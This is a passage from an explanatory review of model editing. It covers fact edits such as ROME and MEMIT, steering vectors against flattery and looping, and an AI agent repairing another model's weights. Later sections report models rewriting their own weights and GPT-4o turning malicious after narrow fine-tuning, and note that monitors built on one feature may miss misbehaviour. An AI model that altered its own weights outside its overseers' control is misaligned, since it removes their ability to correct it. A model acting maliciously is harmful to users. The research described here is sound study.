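*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that join two to four facts, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" After an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister, the answer should no longer be Carrie Johnson. The researchers kept only questions for which GPT-J could recall every separate fact. They gave the model three phrasings of each question and counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

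Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly. After MEMIT inserted false facts, it answered 7.0% correctly, though it recalled 96.2% of the new facts when asked about each one separately. When the edits were real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, ROME and MEMIT each inserted the new facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on the joined questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that these methods were "hard coding" facts into the model.

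### Facts that arrive too late

One cause is that a model may look up a fact at a layer the edit didn't change. To answer the question about the Liberty Bell, the model first has to work out that the bell is in Pennsylvania, which takes several layers. If the edit is in layer 5 and "Pennsylvania" only emerges at layer 12, nothing triggers the edit. For the question about the governor's wife, the edit should instead be early enough for later layers to use the edited fact to find the wife.

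*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by using ROME at different depths in GPT-J. The table shows how often the model answered two-step questions correctly.

| Edited layers | Edited fact needed first | Edited fact needed second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
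| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Six layers between 5 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The falling scores in the middle column are weak evidence, because edits at later layers also work less well on rephrased prompts. The rising scores in the last column are more convincing. The model recalled the new fact on its own much less often with the edit at layer 20 than at layer 5 (28.1% against 79.7%), yet it used the fact more often as a second step.

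Copying the edit into six layers raised the average from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its writing became very repetitive. An operator would be unlikely to accept that trade-off. The extra copies also wouldn't help with reverse questions such as "What office does Josh Shapiro hold?", because ROME writes a fact in only one direction.

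### What an edit leaves open

Even an edit in the right layer specifies very little. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, an October paper, put the problem in terms of identifiability, meaning whether the training data settles what the model will do. Two edited models can both complete "The governor of Pennsylvania is" with "Shapiro" every time and still disagree about the governor's wife. If the edit data gives a question $z$ zero probability, then a perfect fit to that data places no constraint on

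$$P(\text{answer} \mid z)$$

The model's answers then depend on how the method reaches its solution, including which layers it edits and how large its steps are. MEMIT, for example, ties an edit to the subject, as ROME does, so the model may learn the crude rule "when Pennsylvania comes up, answer Shapiro". In three recent models edited with MEMIT, the new answer was more probable than the right one for 70–75% of questions about the subject's other properties, compared with 18–21% of questions about the same property of a different subject.

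Some of this overreach comes from an overlooked engineering setting, the step size. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value vector in large steps, which push it well outside the range of vectors the model normally produces. When Ye and colleagues reduced the step size, MEMIT beat a variant with added constraints for each stage of factual recall. This result counts against the idea that a better understanding of recall leads directly to better edits.

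A deeper worry is that the edit teaches the model a response to a prompt without changing anything like a belief. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that predicting text from a fixed collection never requires a model to revise what it has learned. So even if a model is able to revise beliefs, a few more steps of the same training may not engage that ability.

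To measure the shortfall, they trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on artificial sentences about people, places and organisations. In this invented world some facts make others more likely. Where someone studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_u P(\text{occupation} \mid u)\,P(u)$$

Here $u$ runs over the places where the person might have studied. Suppose 70% of people from one university become politicians, compared with 10% of people from everywhere else. If new evidence raises the probability that someone studied there from zero to 95%, the probability that they are a politician should rise from 10% to 67%. A statistical program did this calculation for every edit, so the researchers could compare the model's answer with the correct one.

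After editing, the model always gave the new answer to the edited prompt. When the edit should also have changed a dependent fact, the model gave the correct new answer about that fact only 1% of the time. An edit could make the model confident that a person had attended a university, but not confident in the same sentence followed by "is true". The model was tiny and had not mastered basic logic even before the edit, so a larger one might do better.

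### Damage to popular facts

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by changing facts it should have left alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations, which need not match the logical links between facts. If that is right, an edit can change answers that are logically unrelated to it.

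In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined which correct answers are most at risk of becoming wrong after an edit. They built a network of 432,562 verified facts, linking those that share a person, place or thing. They then used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, to teach four models false replacements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They counted how many previously correct answers, up to five links from the replaced fact, had become wrong.

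About 36% did, across roughly 139,000 comparisons. A fact counts as popular here if many other facts share its answer. "The Liberty Bell is in Pennsylvania" would probably qualify, because many things are in Pennsylvania. Popular facts were more likely to become wrong in all four models. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, although this was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Pairs with very similar names were at higher risk, but they made up less than 1% of the comparisons, so similar names explain little of the damage.

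Zhang and colleagues suspect that popular facts share more of the model's retrieval mechanisms. In the three models they checked, changing a popular fact altered attention to directly linked entities more than changing a rare one did. Their remedy, PopAnchor, adds a penalty during training when the model's answers to a few questions about popular facts shift. In Qwen3.5-9B, PopAnchor cut the average share of spoiled answers from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting the same number of random facts cut it only to 74.7%.

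These figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary correction. Each false fact came with 150 training questions, and a true update should conflict less with what the model has already learned. The errors also declined little with distance. Without the remedy, Qwen3.5-9B lost 93.9% of correct answers one link away and 74.6% five links away, which looks more like widespread damage than an error spreading from fact to fact. The researchers used fine-tuning, so locate-then-edit methods may behave differently, though Cohen and colleagues found a related problem with ROME, one such method. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

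### When the right answer is undefined

All these tests require someone to know what the edited model should say, and Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody does. Model editing inherits the problem of belief revision, which is how a rational person should change their existing beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution.

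One difficulty is that a new fact may fit many possible worlds. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. It isn't obvious what probability the edited model should assign to "Obama is American". Corrections that only deny something often have this problem. An operator who learns that Wolf has left office, but not who replaced him, can't say what the model should answer instead.

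The right conclusion to draw from an edited fact also depends on one's other beliefs, and the people who write a test may not share the model's background assumptions. A language model may not even have a single set of beliefs to revise. Because it is trained on the writing of millions of people, it may reproduce different people's views in different contexts, in which case an edit could change one of these views and miss the others.

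Missing context is perhaps the most practical difficulty, because an edit usually consists of only a prompt and an answer. "The governor of Pennsylvania is Shapiro" could mean that Wolf has left office, in which case he becomes the predecessor, or that the model was mistaken and Wolf was never governor, in which case he should be removed from the list of governors. ROME would receive the same input in both cases.

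Invented facts make this worse. In one MQuAKE example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and place the University of Glasgow's headquarters in Beijing. The test question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and only "Beijing" counts as correct. A sensible reader might instead conclude that this is a different James Watt, or that "WALL-E" now refers to something other than the film.

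However, most of the failures described so far involve questions with definite answers. When a new governor takes office, anyone can look up who the governor is married to, so ROME's score of 0.3% on real changes is a clear failure. Hase and colleagues still regard editing as necessary, and suggest testing it on facts that changed after a model's training data ended. The operator can also remove much of the ambiguity by writing a fuller correction, such as "Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor in January 2023". This is easy in text but hard with a method that accepts only a subject and a new answer.

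### Reasoning in text

Writing out the reasoning avoids the problem of facts that arrive too late. Once a model has written "The governor of Pennsylvania is Josh Shapiro", the name is part of its input, and it can look up his wife as a one-step question, starting again from the first layer. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that prompting GPT-J to write out its steps raised accuracy on real changes from 0.3% to 11.3% with ROME and from 16.0% to 38.2% with MEND.

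The effect is much larger in recent models. Ye and colleagues put multi-step questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, with no special instructions, and had another model score the replies for agreement with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after editing with ROME, up from 6.4 before. The edited model went through the steps in order in 81.3% of its correct replies, compared with 75% for the unedited model, so the edit had hardly changed its usual way of answering. Older tests required the final answer as a direct continuation of the question, which prevented models from going through the steps first.

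This is good news for weight editing, but replies tended to earn either full marks or none. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% earned full marks and 24.2% earned none. A model can also abandon an edit while reasoning, as Ren and colleagues found, and it doesn't repair other facts that the edit has damaged. In a text-completion test, Qwen3.5-9B still preferred the edited answer for 67% of questions about the subject's other properties.

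Keeping the corrections as text avoids that damage, provided the model uses them. Feng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (January 2026) with 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They first found out which of the necessary facts each model lacked, then supplied those facts with the question. A model passed only if its final answer was right and its reasoning agreed with every necessary fact. Checking the reasoning matters because a model can reach the right answer from an outdated fact, for example if the wives of the former and current presidents were born in the same place.

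On general knowledge, supplying the missing facts raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass rate from 4.5% to 83.6% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 22.9% to 70.8%. Llama-3.2-11B barely improved, from 12.5% to 13.1%. Fine-tuning on the missing facts barely helped any model. When the researchers mixed in the missing facts from 500 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. Irrelevant corrections therefore seem to affect some models much more than others.

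Programming was harder. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the supplied facts faithfully in 77.0% of the problems but passed only 40.6%. A model can correctly use the fact that a software function has changed and still write a program that doesn't work.

Developers can also train the model to reason from corrections. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) describes one such method, CoT2Edit. A larger model writes worked examples that reason from a corrected fact to the answer to a multi-step question. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. After this single round of training, the operator adds each new correction to a searchable store, much as with SCR, and the model reasons from the closest match.

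With Llama-3-8B, CoT2Edit scored 92.0% on MQuAKE's multi-step questions, compared with 73.6% for AlphaEdit. Some of CoT2Edit's training examples came from MQuAKE, so this result may overstate how well the method works. But it also led on related questions in CounterFact, with 93.6% against 67.9%.

CoT2Edit's initial training took up to four hours. An operator could skip it, but without it the system gave the new answer to only 55% of CounterFact's edit prompts, compared with 94% after training. Once trained, the system took about a fifth longer than AlphaEdit to produce each answer. The operator also has to maintain the store and the retriever, and a question that depends on two corrections may fail if the retriever returns only one. On zsRE, CoT2Edit scored 73.1% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 30.7% for AlphaEdit and 100% for a simpler method that puts corrections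 in the prompt.

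## Can a concept or a habit of behaviour be changed from the inside?

Habits are often easier to change from the inside than facts, because pushing the activations in one direction can be enough. Researchers have used this method to stop a small model from repeating itself and to make other models flatter users less. But changing a setting or fine-tuning for a few minutes often works about as well, and a direction that changes a habit isn't necessarily how the model represents it.

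### Making and applying a steering vector

Suppose an operator wants a model to flatter its users less. The operator collects flattering and frank replies to the same questions, runs the model on both sets, and records the residual stream at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{x}_{\text{frank}}$$

Both sets of replies cover the same topics, so most of what they share cancels out, and what remains should mainly reflect flattery. To reduce the habit, the operator subtracts a multiple of this vector at every token while the model runs:

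$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If it is too small nothing changes, and if it is too large the model may write nonsense.

Plain steering makes the same change whether or not the model is misbehaving. Suppose the model's internal state were two numbers instead of thousands, averaging $(3,1)$ for flattering replies and $(1,1)$ for frank ones. The difference is $v = (2,0)$. Subtracting $v$ once moves an average flattering reply to $(1,1)$, as intended, but it also moves an average frank reply to $(-1,1)$, a state that neither kind of reply normally produces.

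### How a weight edit can steer

A change to the weights can make the strength of steering depend on what the model is doing. An MLP layer adds $Wh$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is its output matrix and $h$ its neuron activations. If an editor subtracts $va^{\top}$ from $W$, the output becomes

$$(W - va^{\top})h = Wh - v\,(a \cdot h)$$

The layer now subtracts the steering vector $v$ with strength $a \cdot h$, where the editor chooses $a$ and the neuron activations $h$ change from token to token. In the small example, suppose $h$ is $(4,1)$ during flattery and $(0,1)$ otherwise. With $a = (0.25, 0)$, the strength is 1 during flattery and 0 otherwise, so the edit does not change frank replies.

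This is the same kind of rank-one change that ROME makes, but it strengthens or weakens a habit wherever it appears instead of changing a fact about one subject.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a looping model

The best-known edit of this kind appeared in November 2026 in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra could run Python code on the weights and could run the small model 50 times, each time on a batch of problems or texts. It stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly, which is the result Kundu summarised. Qwen's developers warn of such loops in the model's documentation, and Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem.

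Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair contained a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that loops.
2. It ran the model on all eight and subtracted the average residual stream for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the loop direction $u$.
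3. It looked for the parts of the network that push the residual stream along $u$, and settled on the MLP layers at positions 15 and 19.
4. It changed the columns of those layers' output matrices. Each column $w_j$ is what one neuron adds to the stream, and $u \cdot w_j$ is how far it pushes towards looping. The edit subtracts a multiple of this push:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

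With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer pushes along $u$ at all. With $\alpha = 6$, the value Astra finally chose, a push of 0.1 towards looping becomes a push of 0.5 away from it. Astra found the direction in about 15 minutes but took about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. It compared these options on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
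| A random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| The 64 columns in each layer that push most towards looping, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The final edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%, and cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33%. Accuracy also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

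Others have reproduced these gains from the released weights, but *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out several limitations. Astra couldn't meaningfully improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops; its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each forward-pass limit, and the results were erratic. With 25 passes, the edited Qwen model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and its IFEval score was lower than with 10 passes. Takehi and colleagues also didn't compare the edit with ways of stopping the loops that take less computation.

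Another experiment in the same study is closer to what an operator worried about flattery would need. Researchers had made one of two versions of Gemma 3 270M sycophantic, and Astra had to identify which. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see which earlier words the models attended to in texts it chose, it picked the right version in all three pairs. Guessing would achieve that one time in eight, so the success is weak evidence. The failures suggest that reading a habit straight from the weights is still hard.

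### Was this a new kind of editing?

Takehi and colleagues present the repair as a language model reading and writing weights natively, and predict that such models will soon do much of what training algorithms do now. Several critics accept the result but describe it differently.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that Astra used ordinary activation steering with well-chosen synthetic data. In the notation above, Astra's edit is the case where $v$ is the loop direction and $a$ is made from the columns' pushes along $v$. Wang and colleagues improved the repair by training $a$, which they call a sensing vector because it determines how strongly to push at each token. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real output did. Those texts were probably Astra's most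 useful contribution, since the rest of the method was standard.

Barry argues that Astra spent most of its time solving a linear program by trial and error. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the editor wants a strong push on tokens inside a loop and almost none on productive tokens, using as few columns as possible:

$$\min_a \sum_j |a_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \cdot h_t \ge \delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |a \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}$$

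Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of $a$ to exactly zero, so the program determines the columns as well as the amounts. No choice of $a$ satisfies every constraint, so Barry penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Each solution takes about a minute. With Astra's direction, the program scored about the same as Astra's edit on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%) and changed about 16,000 weights, an eighth as many as Astra's edit. It scored 47.8% with a direction that a simple repetition detector found in the model's own output.

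*Tree-Ising* (Salloum and Ali, 2026) replaced Astra's search with an optimiser that flips the signs of selected weights or multiplies them by small powers of two. The resulting edit scored 54.6%, against 51.7% for Astra's. One run cost about $0.90, while Astra's search cost about $312. However, the optimiser reused Astra's two layers and set the strength of its edit by reference to Astra's, so it was refining a known repair. The larger Qwen3.5-2B is a better test because no earlier edit existed for it. On that model, the method chose layers using the model's own activations and raised GSM8K accuracy from 21.6% to 69.4%.

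Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects to grouping unlike experiments. Astra used only raw numbers to name the games that small networks had learned to play, and it repaired a game controller without running it, but those networks had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python programs, and for the Qwen repair it could also run the model. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that a competent human researcher would have tried the same steering method.

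The critics are persuasive about the method, but it may matter more to an operator that an AI agent diagnosed the fault and produced a working edit within a day, even if every technique it used was familiar. The objection that the operator might not have needed the edit is harder to answer.

### Simpler ways to stop the loops

*Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) supplied much of the missing comparison. The study changed only the model's text-generation settings and left its weights alone. The table shows some of these settings beside Astra's edit.

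| Change | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 13.7% | 30,900 |
| More random choice of words | 17.6% | 33.2% | 29,600 |
| Reasoning cut off after 8,192 tokens, then an answer | 33.4% | 53.7% | 10,900 |
| Thinking mode switched off | 48.6% | 58.1% | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7% | 67.6% | 21,900 |

Switching off thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before its final answer, recovered 93% of the gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K, but only 56% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. On those questions, the edit beat every alternative setting.

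The researchers also tested whether the edit had given the model any new ability. They took the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model looped in all four attempts, and let it try each one 32 more times under eight different settings. It solved all but 101 at least once. Of the edited model's correct answers on the 426 problems, 97.7% were to problems the unedited model had solved in those extra attempts. On the remaining 101, with 32 attempts each, the edited model solved 36 and the unedited model with thinking off solved 55. The edit therefore seems mostly to have let the model finish problems it could already solve. However, the test has limited power to detect new ability on MATH-500, since a version trained on a larger model's solutions didn't beat the unedited model with thinking off either.

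Astra's edit makes a single answer more reliable. It beat the best alternative setting by 3.1 percentage points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K, counting only finished answers as correct. But the edited model writes much more. If the operator generates several short answers with thinking off, using no more tokens in total than the edited model uses for one answer, and takes the most common one, accuracy on MATH-500 reaches 56.1%.

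Brief fine-tuning is another alternative. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) first had Qwen3.5-0.8B answer practice problems with thinking off and kept the correct answers. Syed then used a gradient to find the weights that would do most to make those answers likely in thinking mode, and trained only those weights. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing between 140 and 139,750 weights raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough.

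Astra's edit does poorly at such short lengths because the model still reasons for a long time. The fine-tuned versions did better at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, but under the original limit of 32,768 tokens, the edited model scored 52.1%, against about 45.7% for the fine-tuned versions. Which repair is better depends on how much computation the operator can allow for each answer.

The fine-tuning turned out to contain a steering vector too. In the version with 1,398 changed weights, 64% of the changes were in four columns that multiply nearly constant activations. If such an activation stays close to $\mu$ and its column changes by $\Delta$, the layer adds roughly

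$$b = \mu\,\Delta$$

at every token. In the notation used earlier, $a \cdot h$ hardly varies. Syed tested this on an edit confined to those four columns by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%.

Astra's edit subtracts more along the loop direction when the model loops, but it also subtracts in answers that finish. In layer 15, the edited neurons originally wrote 0.098 along that direction during loops and 0.063 in answers that finished. With $\alpha = 6$, the edit subtracts about 0.59 during loops and 0.38 in answers that finish.

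The two edits also act in different places. Syed's four columns are in the first three layers, and the vectors they add are nearly perpendicular to Astra's loop direction. Yang and colleagues gave the same task to two other AI agents, and each found a different edit that helped. So layers 15 and 19 needn't be where the looping comes from. Placement still matters, though. Changing 1,398 randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 16.3%, although changing 139,750 raised it to 43.4%. An edit the size of Astra's may be tiny relative to the whole model but large enough to stop loops from almost anywhere in it.

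### Models that edit themselves

If a model could diagnose and repair its own weights, operators would not need a stronger model to do it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 27 billion weights could do this. Each model received its graded answers to practice problems. It could read and change a copy of its weights and run that copy up to 20 times, but the software blocked any form of training.

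The smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion one added random noise, which reduced its score to zero in its own tests. It eventually withdrew its changes. The 9-billion one submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-weight model did better. In one session, it compared its activations on finished answers with those on answers that ran out of tokens, and found a direction that separated them. It then removed 5% of that direction from what layer 8 writes to the residual stream, the same type of edit as Astra's but with a strength of 0.05 instead of 6. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

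The largest gain, 6.6 percentage points, came from a later session under a slightly different procedure, in which the researchers' software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight such sessions. The successful edit raised one bias setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer (linear attention needs less computation, and these models use it in most layers). This uniform change didn't depend on finding a representation of the fault. The measured direction, which is closer to reading a fault and correcting it, gained only 1.1 points.

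Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The intact model, told only that some weights were corrupt, identified the right matrix because one weight in it was 1,397 times the typical size. The intact model then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which restored the damaged copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping values in the identified matrix alone would have restored it to 55.0%.

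The repair also worked on image problems, though the model had tested it only on text, and restored 83% of the original accuracy across six sets. This is a good demonstration of finding a fault and fixing it in place. But noise this strong is obvious in the weights, and a bad habit learned in training would usually be harder to find.

### Character traits

Flattery, malice and a tendency to invent facts are harder to define than endless repetition. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in a paper of that name. Given a short description of a trait, their software uses a language model to write instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The persona vector is the average activation for replies that show the trait minus the average for replies that don't.

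Subtracting the vector reduced the trait, though strong steering could also lower the model's general ability. The researchers found that adding the vector during fine-tuning on troublesome data and removing it afterwards often worked better. When the vector already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT‑4o began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects after it was fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong advice. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature that became more active in the misaligned models and that responded to the words of morally dubious characters. Adding the feature's direction to a normal model's activations produced similar misbehaviour, and subtracting it from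 a misaligned model's activations reduced the misbehaviour.

Brief fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. For the operator of such a model, the feature is most useful as an explanation and a warning sign, because ordinary training can fix the fault without it. The feature could also help check that the training has worked, although a monitor built on it may miss misbehaviour that arises in another way.

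*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* combines steering with fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, and then subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the original model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Both this method and persona vectors used training examples from a narrow set of simple questions, and the researchers tested them on quite different ones. On those questions, persona vectors changed sycophancy surprisingly little. Weight arithmetic worked better, particularly at changing what the model said rather than its tone. This difference matters because a model that sounds less flattering but still agrees with a user's false belief has not improved.

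Activation steering also left more contradictions between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. In another test, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems that they should never refuse, and wanted them to keep refusing harmful requests that looked like mathematics problems. Mixing some examples of refusal into ordinary training generalized surprisingly well, and weight arithmetic also worked, but activation steering with the same refusal data didn't. The comparison covers only one kind of activation steering, and the researchers checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests.

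Prompting is the simplest alternative, because the operator only has to ask the model to stop flattering people. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a form of steering and examines how it changes the activations. An instruction shifts them by different amounts at different tokens, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. The researchers therefore trained small models to estimate the right strength for each token from the activations, as the vector $a$ does in a weight edit.

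This approach improved on existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can bring a chosen concept into a model's text, and in steering towards personas. Prompting remained better on IFEval, where instructions can be too complex for a single steering direction to represent. Steering might suit a request to be less flattering, but one direction may not capture the condition in a policy such as "correct the user's factual errors, but don't argue about matters of taste".

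### One direction can have several effects

Steering seems to support the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept in a model has its own direction. Under this hypothesis, more of a direction means more of its concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. If this were reliably true, an operator could use steering vectors as independent controls.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives two counterexamples. In the first, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ and four strengths so that

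$$\alpha_1 v, \quad \alpha_2 v, \quad \alpha_3 v, \quad \alpha_4 v$$

each steer a language model towards a different task, one of which is to write with negative sentiment. Increasing the strength therefore doesn't give more of the same behaviour. In the second, two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ each steer well for their own task, but their sum $v_1 + v_2$ steers for a third task unrelated to either.

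Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which searches for whatever vector produces the required behaviour, so one could object that they are unnatural and that nothing similar need occur in normal use. Hewitt replies that differences between averages are no more natural, because an average of activations in such a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object. Directions from sparse autoencoders are no more natural either. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better while preserving the quality of the text, so it would be strange to single them out as artificial. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

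The reply is a convincing warning against assuming linearity, but the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in practice. Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties, and an operator who averages flattering and frank replies probably won't find one by accident. In Astra's practice results, the effect of steering was much simpler, and accuracy rose steadily as the strength went from 1 to 3.

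Even so, ordinary corrections can combine in ways that are hard to predict. Syed added the largest fine-tuned edit to Astra's edit at three different strengths. Under the limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit alone scored 52.1% on MATH-500. Adding the second edit at quarter strength raised the score to 59.8%, and half strength raised it to 62.2%, with about half as many tokens per answer. At full strength, the score fell to 49.7% because the model stopped reasoning too early. Testing each edit separately would have shown an operator that both worked, but not that the combination worked best with the second edit at half strength, or that adding it at full strength was worse than using Astra's edit alone.

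## Are models that are built to be inspected easier to correct?

Models built to be inspected are easier to correct when someone can name the fault, such as a classifier's reliance on the wrong feature. In the best cases, an editor can make a lasting correction within minutes, without new data. But designing a model this way can make it less accurate, and edits can make it worse. Most of the evidence comes from models that classify images or patient records, and there is much less for language models.

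### Rewriting a rule in an ordinary classifier

An ordinary image classifier has no part labelled "wheel", so an editor has to find the concept through examples. To make a classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones, Santurkar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a picture of a car and mark where the wheels are.
2. Make a copy in which the wheels are wooden.
3. Run both pictures through the network. At the position of the wheels, record what enters a chosen layer for the wooden wheels (the keys) and what leaves it for the ordinary wheels (the values).
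4. Change the layer's weights so that those keys produce those values.

The change has the same form as ROME's, with $C$ defined as before:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the main direction that the keys share, and an optimiser searches for the column $\lambda$. The edit never uses the label "car", which may be why it also helps with scooters and trucks. Fine-tuning on the same picture teaches the network only that this picture shows a car.

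One pair of pictures is enough for an edit, although the large improvements in other classes described earlier came from three pairs. In one test, the researchers replaced the road in a single picture of a police van with snow. After an edit using this pair, the classifier recognised several kinds of vehicle more often in real photographs of snowy roads, while fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. The edit also did little harm where snow matters, causing only three more errors on 246 test pictures containing snow.

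In another test, which used only six images, a classifier mistook household objects for iPods when they had a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. One edit, which made the network treat the word as blank space, fixed every such error. Fine-tuning fixed many but caused new ones, such as associating the word with the object in the training picture.

The method also needs more data than the one example used for the edit, because the researchers used many other altered pictures to choose the layer and settings. They could generate these pictures automatically, and the comparison with fine-tuning is still fair because they chose its settings in the same way. But an operator with only one picture would have to borrow settings that had worked for other edits.

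### Decisions made from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model removes the need to search for a concept, because each concept has its own labelled number. One part of the model, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part, $f$, decides from those concepts alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

Suppose a model classifies pictures of moles using two concepts that can indicate melanoma, a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks. It computes

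$$s = 3\,c_{\text{veil}} + 2\,c_{\text{streaks}} - 2$$

and calls the mole malignant if $s$ is above zero. For one patient, it predicts 0.1 for the veil and 0.6 for the streaks, so $s = 0.3 + 1.2 - 2 = -0.5$ and the answer is "benign". A dermatologist looks at the picture, sees an obvious veil and overwrites 0.1 with 1. Now $s = 3 + 1.2 - 2 = 2.2$, and the answer changes to "malignant".

This corrects the result for one patient but not the model. As Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, the fault in the concept predictor remains, so the next patient with a similar veil may get the same wrong answer. A lasting correction has to change $g$ or $f$, and the concept scores help an editor decide which. The fault is in $g$ if the model often gives obvious veils a score of 0.1, and in $f$ if it scores veils correctly but gives them too little weight. If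 the fault is in $f$, the editor can change the number 3 directly.

### Adding a bottleneck to an existing network

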